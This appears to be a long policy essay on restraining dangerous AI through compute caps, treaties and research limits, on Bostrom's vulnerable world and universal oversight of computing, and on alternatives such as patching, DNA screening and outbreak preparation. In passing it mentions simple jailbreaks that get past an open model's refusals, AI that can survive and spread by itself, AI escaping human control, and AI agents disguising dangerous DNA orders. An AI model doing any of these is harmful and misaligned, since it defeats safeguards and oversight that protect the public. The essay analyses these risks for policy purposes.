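The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. A gaming PC could repeat them in two weeks. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, because they only rearranged existing calculations to run faster, though testing some of these required a lot of hardware. For example, developing ZeRO, a way to split a large model among many chips, used the equivalent of 50 H100s.

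Newer innovations used more computation. Among those that used a significant amount, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and limits on hardware would then slow research more. But researchers may have used more computation because they had more available. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, and researchers with fewer chips would probably waste less. They might also concentrate on methods that suit small machines, which would weaken a limit on cluster size even faster.

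### Objections to enforcing the draft

The largest data centres are easy to find from satellite images and power lines. Scher and colleagues propose registering clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those over 1,000 by day 10 and those over 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest would take until the second year, although the treaty text gives governments 120 days for all of them. To find small clusters, officials would use sales records, interviews, undercover purchases and payments to owners who come forward. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16.

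Chips with built-in monitoring could make inspection easier, but they may arrive too late. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. One of these is a tamper-resistant counter inside each chip that records how many operations it performs. Developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years, and getting them into enough chips would take another 4 years. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, compared with the 5.7 years that the 16-chip limit would last at the threefold rate. Until then, inspectors can visit data centres, but they can't continuously monitor thousands of small sites.

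Governments may also refuse to take part. The United States and China would run the agreement at first, and each could veto its decisions. Countries could respond to violations with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets the producing countries switch the chips off remotely, and warns that officials could abuse a chip registry.

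The research restrictions would bar people from teaching, publishing or funding prohibited research, which raises questions about free inquiry. Officials would also have to decide which improvements are general and which serve a particular use. Scher and colleagues point to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, even outside government. American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

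Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a race to superintelligence could be worse for freedom, because it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Their argument depends on the claims that superintelligence is near and that nothing milder would stop it.

The research rules would be easiest to enforce at the top companies, which employ about 5,000 researchers by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Officials could interview these researchers and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people pursuing a different approach on ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

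AI systems that do research could undermine the rules altogether. Barnett notes that restrictions aimed at human researchers become much less effective once AI can do their work. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of AI research. In July 2026, METR's agents achieved little even with 32 H100s, twice the draft's limit, but a more inventive model might need less computing power. Inspectors could look for research at large data centres, but not on unregistered machines.

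### Which losses of control cannot be undone

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI and judges how reversible each one is:

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Continued progress in algorithms | Losing track of existing chips | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| New kinds of AI, or large gains from running models longer | Losing track of new chip production | Political influence of AI companies |
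| Developing a catastrophically dangerous model | Training across scattered sites | States refusing inspection |
| Releasing such a model | Failure of research restrictions | Weak deterrence and enforcement |
| Releasing AI that can survive and spread by itself | Society's dependence on AI | |
| | Geopolitical changes | |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, but the pattern makes sense. A government can rebuild a failed inspection system or buy back chips, but it cannot erase knowledge of a published method or prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model. Training leaves many copies of the parameters on different machines, and a developer could secretly keep one.

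Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell in advance when the last chance to restrain AI will pass. Waiting five years for better evidence would also mean that the treaty's limits had to be much tighter, because people with small clusters could still use every method published in the meantime.

### An agreement that weakens as chips accumulate

A treaty can also weaken without any new algorithms if countries keep adding chips while it is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop making AI more capable, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but one that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months, even though the gap in ability is the same. The longer the pause lasts,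 the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond.

Gan then calculates when the agreement would stop being worth its cost. Suppose inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month and have w months to do so. The chance that they miss it is e^(−mw). In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

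3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will pay for m above 1.5 / 27 = 0.056. The window must then be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months, and it becomes shorter than that after 18.9 months.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement can't work from the start. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts 25.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the two would never reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

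Gan describes the values as illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. The problem does not depend on them, because more chips let a cheater move faster. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could limit the number of AI chips made each year, which would make the window shrink more slowly. Better algorithms that leaked out during the pause would still shorten it.

### Limiting ability instead of computing power

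A limit on what AI can do would not become outdated as training takes less computing power. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their systems exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

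Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It equals e^loss, where loss is the average prediction error per token from the scaling laws described earlier. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. The treaty would cover any model whose perplexity fell to the agreed limit, whether training it took 10^26 FLOP or 10^22.

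Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. For example, a limit on the perplexity of GLM-5.3's base model would not have accounted for the hacking ability that further training added.

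Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit ability directly, which might work better. They chose to limit FLOP instead because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. By the time a test shows that a model is too capable, someone may have copied it. A limit on ability also binds only developers who submit their models for testing. Someone training in secret on 16 unregistered H100s would not submit a model, so governments would still have to find the chips.

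## The argument for overseeing all computation

Limits on computing clusters protect people only while dangerous AI needs a cluster. If it ever needs no more than a gaming PC, the reasoning behind those limits seems to require oversight of every PC. This argument is older than today's language models.

### Yudkowsky's law of mad science

Yudkowsky (2006) proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point" every eighteen months. The proposal appeared in a draft of a chapter published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*.

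The rate is a joke, not a measurement, but taking it literally shows how a slow, steady fall in the ability required can make the number of dangerous people grow very fast. If the minimum IQ started at 160, about 260,000 people in the world would qualify. After 22.5 years it would be 145, and about 11 million people would qualify. After another 22.5 years it would be 130, and about 190 million would.

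Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of hardware. The more computing power people have, the less they need to understand to build AI by brute force, so more people can do it. Better algorithms also let more people build AI, because the same AI then takes less computing power.

Yudkowsky also noticed that AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that matters for control. Governments can guard plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw material for AI is already in everyone's phone and dishwasher, and only the knowledge is missing. He did not conclude that governments should watch the dishwashers. He doubted that rules on supercomputers would prevent AI, and thought the first powerful AI had to be a safe one. By 2023 he wanted governments to shut down large GPU clusters and then keep lowering the permitted size, according to the forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*

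### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

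- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

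Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments might have banned physics research or confiscated all glass, and enforced these measures with informants, police raids and constant monitoring.

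Dangerous AI that needs a gigawatt data center campus resembles the real atomic bomb, because few can build it and others can see them doing so. If it needed only one gaming PC, it would resemble "easy nukes", meaning nuclear weapons that many people could build in secret.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. Watching what individuals do is central to only one of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Would watching individuals help? |
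|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | Yes |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by causing mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the attacker could survive | Little, and it could make matters worse |
| 2b | Many people gain by doing slight damage that adds up | A far more severe form of global warming | Only if the damaging acts are hard to see |
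| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even careful people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Only if the overseers know what to look for |

For easy nukes, Bostrom thinks states may need "extremely effective preventive policing", which means watching people closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it. A race between states instead requires an authority strong enough to make them cooperate. Some dangers require both the policing and the authority. For example, if one person can start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that refuses to police its citizens endangers all the others.

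### The argument restated for computing

Applied to computers, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that can cause a catastrophe will run on devices that ordinary people own.
2. Some of the owners will misuse it or lose control of it.
3. One success is enough for a catastrophe.
4. No defence will be good enough to prevent the harm.
5. So someone must oversee every device that could run such an AI.

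The evidence that dangerous AI will spread to common devices is decent for gaming PCs and poor for anything much smaller. Training takes less computing power each year, models that run on home computers trailed frontier models by about a year or less on most tests, and the brain may compute no faster than a gaming graphics card. Ansari says that further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it originally. But a washing machine's chip has far too little memory for a system with much knowledge of the world, so "all computation" is an exaggeration even if the rest of the argument works.

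How small a machine oversight would have to cover depends partly on whether people can link small machines together. Because they might, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests a legal limit at least a thousand times below the dangerous level. If one gaming PC at 10^14 FLOP/s were dangerous, the limit would be at most 10^11 FLOP/s. Every modern phone exceeds that, but a microcontroller does not.

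The premise about misuse and accidents gets stronger as the number of owners grows. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. He also mentions hackers who have shut down city services for ransom, though he expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky worries more about mistakes. Few people would knowingly press a button that would destroy the world, but someone might press it believing it did something else. An owner who wrongly thinks an AI is friendly could be kind, careful and have no criminal record, so a search for people with bad intentions would miss them.

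Whether one success is enough depends on the weapon. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. Engineered disease supports the premise that one success is enough much better than hacking does, since defenders can usually repair computers. The argument can also work without that premise if many smaller attacks add up, as they would if nuclear bombs were easy to make.

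The weakest premise is that no defence will be good enough, because it has to hold for every possible defence, including those not yet invented. Even a brilliant AI on a gaming PC can't release a pathogen until someone obtains the materials and does the laboratory work, and defenders have a chance to intervene at both steps without monitoring any computers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is moving towards easy nukes at all, and warns against relying too much on governance.

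The conclusion also needs the missing premise that oversight would work and would do less harm than it prevents. Otherwise, oversight would not make sense even if all defences failed.

An argument with several likely premises can still have an unlikely conclusion. If each of the four premises has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.7^4, or about 24%. Bostrom would answer that the case for preparing is roughly proportional to that probability, and that a 24% chance of devastation is a strong reason to prepare.

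### Why oversight would have to be nearly complete

Suppose a million people each own a machine that can run a dangerous AI, and each person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If these chances are independent, the risk of at least one disaster that year is about 63%, the same as in the earlier example of 10,000 people with a one-in-10,000 chance each.

If overseers watch 99% of the owners and never miss anything, 10,000 remain unwatched. The yearly risk falls to about 1%, which still adds up over time.

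| Share of owners overseen | Owners left | Risk in one year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Overseers' mistakes add as much risk as gaps in their coverage. If they watch 99% of owners but miss 1% of the disasters those owners would cause, the yearly risk doubles from 1% to 2%.

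Overseeing all computation also gets harder as dangerous AI needs less hardware. If a billion people had suitable devices and each posed the same risk, overseers would have to cover 99.999% of them to bring the overall yearly risk down to 1%.

Bostrom makes a similar point about reducing the number of people who want to cause destruction. He thinks halving that number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose a million exist, and the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the million prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between 500,000 and a million, which has a probability of log10(2) / 6, or about 5%. Stopping 99% of them would raise the probability of preventing devastation to only a third.

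### Are the risks independent and equal?

The 63% figure depends on each owner's risk being independent of the others'. But the biggest uncertainty is whether the AI is capable enough to cause a disaster, and that is the same for all of them.

Suppose there is a 99% chance that nobody can cause a disaster with the AI, and a 1% chance that each owner has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one each year. The average risk per owner is still one in a million, but the risk of a disaster in the first year is now about 1% instead of 63%. Overseeing 99% of owners would reduce it only to 0.6%, because if the AI is dangerous, the 10,000 unwatched owners would still cause about one disaster a year. The risk also no longer adds up in the same way over time, because after a few years with no oversight and no disaster, people could be fairly confident that this AI is harmless, at least until someone improves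 it.

An attack can also make others more or less likely. Bostrom expects the first one to give other people the idea, but it could also frighten governments into protecting themselves, if enough of civilisation survives.

The assumption of equal risk is wrong too, though it isn't obvious which way this changes the result. Suppose 100 of the million owners each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and everyone else has none. The total is again 63%. If overseers could identify those 100 people, they could leave the other 999,900 alone. But people who plan an attack have the most reason to avoid oversight. If 50 of the 100 manage to be among the unwatched 1%, the yearly risk is

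1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%,

even though overseers watch 99% of all owners. Coverage figures are more meaningful for accidents, because a careless owner has no reason to hide.

The calculation shows that if many people each have even a tiny, independent chance of causing a catastrophe, oversight that would be excellent by the standards of ordinary policing could still fail. It does not reliably estimate the risk.

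### What oversight would cost

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. Software scans for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person a year, or a little over $1 trillion in total, which Bostrom puts at less than 1% of world output. He thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

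The Panopticon would be cheap compared with the economic losses it might prevent. Losing half of world output for ten years would cost five years' output, so a system that costs 1% of output a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly risk of such a loss by 0.2 percentage points. But the Panopticon monitors people, and an AI can work for weeks in an empty room, so overseeing all computation would mean monitoring the machines as well.

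False alarms would be a larger burden. If there were a million owners and the overseers wrongly suspected one in a thousand each year, there would be 1,000 innocent suspects for each real disaster in the example above. Bostrom thinks the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter, but only after attacks had destroyed a few great cities.

**Oversight could itself lead to a lasting catastrophe.** Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch 16 million, and a regime that depends on so many people can lose their loyalty. AI removes much of that dependence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and notes that police departments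 in the United States have used it to predict crime. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong oversight often fail to protect people's rights in their surveillance programmes.

Bostrom has two replies. Engineers could design the system so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it, and each sees only the information they need. A careful system built in calm times might also prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic. The first reply depends on those parties staying independent for as long as the system exists. The second works only if someone would otherwise build the worse system. If the oversight system carried a 1% yearly chance of permanent tyranny, the risk would add up to 39% over 50 years, the same as the risk of catastrophe that remains when overseers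 miss 1% of owners.

**Nobody can take back the billions of devices that already exist.** *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* predicts that an immediate ban on powerful computers would cause chaos and that a gradual one would create a black market. It is also unclear which computers a ban should cover. The post describes a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, as almost certainly safe and a top supercomputer, which is 2.4 trillion times faster, as almost certainly dangerous, but the right cutoff could be anywhere between them.

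Supporters of oversight can reply that governments could start with new chips, which come from a small number of factories, and wait for old devices to wear out. But if half of the old devices stopped working every five years, it would take 33 years for 99% of them to be gone. By then, better algorithms might have made the surviving ones more dangerous.

**Someone has to enforce the rules everywhere.** Detecting a dangerous program achieves nothing unless someone can stop it in time. A country with 1% of the world's suitable machines could bring coverage down to 99% by refusing to take part. A country of about 8 million people with an average number of machines per person could bring it down to 99.9%. Other countries would need a way to compel it, perhaps by military force, which even the draft treaty on clusters allows as a last resort. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could impose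 the system on everyone else, which would solve enforcement but make tyranny more likely. The enforcers would also need powerful computers, which someone would have to oversee.

**Governments might act too early because of a wrong forecast.** At the published rates of progress, it could take anywhere from three years to more than 25 before a gaming PC can train a model equal to the best of 2026, and physical or algorithmic limits might prevent it from ever doing so. If governments built the oversight system 20 years before they needed it, people would needlessly lose 20 years of privacy, and the system might be hard to dismantle.

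Bostrom replies that waiting is risky too. A surveillance system takes many years to build, but a blogger could publish a method of mass destruction tomorrow and leave governments only hours or days to respond. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future government could immediately use for repression.

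His example of the blogger fits a sudden discovery better than a gradual trend. So far, AI models have usually run on large servers well before similar ones could run on home computers, which gives governments some warning. But a new algorithm that needed much less hardware could remove most of that warning, and the brain is evidence that such an algorithm may exist.

### "Unavoidable" only under certain conditions

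Bostrom does not claim that universal surveillance is inevitable, or even desirable overall. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis covers only what happens if technology keeps developing and the world stays as it is. In principle, people could also restrict dangerous research or change the motives of would-be attackers. Bostrom expects limited results from either as a general solution, but recommends starting with narrower measures, such as closer control of biological laboratories.

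In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) hope that consumer computers can stay exempt from monitoring. They say this might fail if advanced models have already spread or if dangerous AI has come to need very little computing power. They list restricting consumer computers as an option, but rate the technology for it as not ready. They also warn that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take far more invasive measures than preventing it, and might not be possible.

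People who care about privacy usually oppose government control of computing, but they may have good reason to support strict limits on a few hundred data centres now, if those limits make it less likely that a frightened government will later demand access to every home computer. This reasoning works only if the limits delay dangerous AI and society uses the time to build defences. It also doesn't show that universal oversight would be possible if the limits failed, even if it were then necessary.

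## What could be done instead of overseeing all computation

A lasting alternative to overseeing all computation must still work once dangerous AI runs on a gaming PC. Limits on computing clusters would fail at that point. Measures are more likely to last if they act on something other than the attacker's computer, such as the software under attack or the DNA needed to make a pathogen. Some measures that will not last are still worth having, because they give people time to put better ones in place.

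### Using the time before an ability spreads

Toner (2025), an AI policy researcher, separates two policy aims in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first is to keep track of the most advanced systems, which stays feasible because those systems always need the largest machines. The second is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, away from people who would misuse it, and this gets harder every year. Toner compares the second aim to controlling uranium in a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less of it. Eventually, the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

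Toner proposes treating the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first widely available one as an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and better forecasts let defenders start sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions on what AI can do.

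For hacking, the buffer has one deadline for servers and a later one for gaming PCs. Anyone with a server could run GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the densing law holds, a similar model will run on gaming PCs about 20 months after that announcement.

Biology shows how slowly governments can use the buffer between when a dangerous AI capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Toner thought in 2025 that this buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. The main US rule on ordering synthetic DNA introduced since then does not take full effect until October 2027.

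Toner does not promise that the approach will work. Several new threats could arrive within a few years of each other. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less hopeful about adapting to AI that escapes human control.

### What defenders fixed with Mythos Preview

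Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives defenders early use of Mythos Preview, is the best test of an adaptation buffer so far. Software companies, which held about 50 places in the programme, found flaws quickly and could fix their own products. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

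Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, as Carlini and colleagues reported. The later counts are:

| Date (2026) | Flaws reported to open-source developers | Patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May (serious flaws only) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
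| 2 November | 5,087 | 217 | 4% |
| 30 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The November figures come from two EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Developers are unlikely to have fixed 412 flaws in four weeks, so the lower number is probably an undercount. The security company VulnCheck had already linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed on Anthropic's own list. Even the higher number leaves 4,458 flaws open. At the average pace since April, fixing them would take about four and a half years, though many of the reports are recent and the pace may improve.

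VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of the model's findings, which makes the programme look worse than it was, because nobody has checked most of those findings. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 of them.

Too few people are available to check and patch software flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offers projects free scans. VulnCheck notes that this moves the checking to the projects, and that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports. Companies that repair their own code have less of this problem. Anthropic's business customers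 used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Unpatched flaws are also becoming harder to keep secret. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that others are finding the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that this is happening more often. From January 2027, Anthropic will give developers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the flaw. It makes exceptions for software that often can't be fixed that fast, such as software used in critical infrastructure.

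It is unclear whether all this prevented any attacks. VulnCheck knows of only 2 flaws, out of the 442 catalogued, that attackers have used. That could mean the patches came in time or that few of the flaws were useful to attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that outsiders have to trust Anthropic because it withholds the details.

An installed patch protects just as well against an AI running on a gaming PC as against one running in a data centre. Glasswing's method therefore works wherever people install updates, even if dangerous AI needs little computing power.

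### What rules on publishing models can still do

A rule against publishing dangerous models could matter a great deal, because until a gaming PC can train such a model, its owner can only get one that somebody with larger machines has trained. By the earlier estimates, it will take between three and more than 25 years before a gaming PC can train a model as capable as a 2026 frontier model. But if developers release their models openly, a gaming PC could run one as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 by about the end of 2027.

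This is difficult because every capable developer in every country has to comply and prevent its models from being stolen. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance per year of publishing a dangerous model or losing one to theft, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Governments have much more power over models that stay on a company's servers than over open-weight models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. No government could have GLM-5.3 switched off this way, because it is open-weight. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for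 Peace* argues, in discussing weapons of mass destruction, that once a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce safeguards or check what the model is for.

A developer could instead publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak form of this. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, without changing the model.

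Removing dangerous material from the training data is more thorough than training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because the model never learns the material. However, it is unlikely to stop a model from learning to hack. Mythos Preview gained that skill from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which developers still want even if they filter out cyberattack material.

Filtering should work better against dangers that depend on obscure facts, because a model cannot deduce those facts and a small one can store few of them. An attacker who has the missing documents can still give them to the model or train it on them, but many would-be attackers don't have them and wouldn't know which ones they need. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders and honest researchers.

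### Controlling DNA and laboratories

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Once the hardware is common, AI has no similar ingredient to control, though engineered pathogens might.

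*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank IFP, argues that synthetic DNA is the best place to intervene, because almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA and few companies can make the complex sequences. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. IFP estimates that about 80% of suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully.

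Screening by some suppliers but not all can work only if attackers don't know which ones screen. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and an attacker needs orders from three suppliers chosen at random. The chance that none of the three screens is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from those instead.

The 80% figure is a goal, not current coverage. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, but do not estimate how many do so now. The legal coverage is clearer. Screening in the United States was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the White House published a policy that binds only buyers with federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main rules:

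- These buyers may use only certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and report suspicious ones.
- New benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

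Private laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt from the rules, although suppliers may choose to screen everyone. Two bills in Congress could extend the rules to the whole American market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American buyers.

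An attacker could get around the policy in other ways. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom 王 (2026) quotes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, warns that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter existing DNA without synthesising any. Monrad and colleagues add that joining short fragments has become easier and that AI agents may be able to disguise a dangerous order. The group knows of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

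AI on a gaming PC can therefore weaken screening, but it can't manufacture DNA. Sentinel Bio, the non-profit where Monrad and colleagues work, is also starting work on other things an attacker may need, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens. Each gives defenders another chance to notice an attacker without looking inside anyone's computer.

### Catching and slowing an outbreak

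If an attacker gets past those controls, defenders can still limit the damage. Toner suggests better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, drugs that work against many viruses, and factories ready to produce new vaccines. Toner is not a biosecurity expert and offers these only as examples.

Delays matter most at the start of an outbreak. If infections double every week, detecting the outbreak three weeks earlier means an eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. Protective equipment is useful immediately, whatever the pathogen, while a vaccine takes months.

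A simple model shows how many people would have to use such equipment. Suppose each infected person infects R others, and a good mask blocks 80% of the infections its wearer would otherwise cause. If a share c of people wear one, each infected person infects

R × (1 − 0.8c)

others, and the outbreak shrinks when this falls below 1. For R = 2, 63% of people have to wear masks. This is far easier than oversight of computers, which might have to cover 99.9% of owners because each one left out could start a disaster alone. But for a disease as contagious as measles, with an R of about 15, each infected person would still infect three others even if everyone wore a mask. Defenders would also need clean air in buildings, isolation or a vaccine.

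These preparations also work against natural pandemics, which is why Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. The spending would not be wasted even if AI never helped anyone build a pathogen.

### Protective AI and decentralised defence

A government or company with far more computing power than any attacker could also run a powerful AI to protect everyone else. How much surveillance that requires depends on when the AI is supposed to step in.

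An AI that repairs software, looks for intruders on its owner's network or searches sewage samples for new pathogens needs no access to private computers. It makes the defences above faster, but it usually acts after an attacker has started. To stop someone from planning an attack with an AI on a gaming PC, the protective AI would have to monitor that PC, or infer what it is doing from the person's messages, purchases and movements. It would also need the power to intervene in every country. This would be universal surveillance with an AI in place of the human officers, with the same gaps in coverage and the same risk of tyranny. Whoever controlled the AI would have more power than the police of any existing state.

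An AI might also be less intrusive than human officers in one respect, since it could examine private data, report only real threats and delete everything else. But the public would have to trust that its owners had not secretly told it to look for anything else, such as political opponents.

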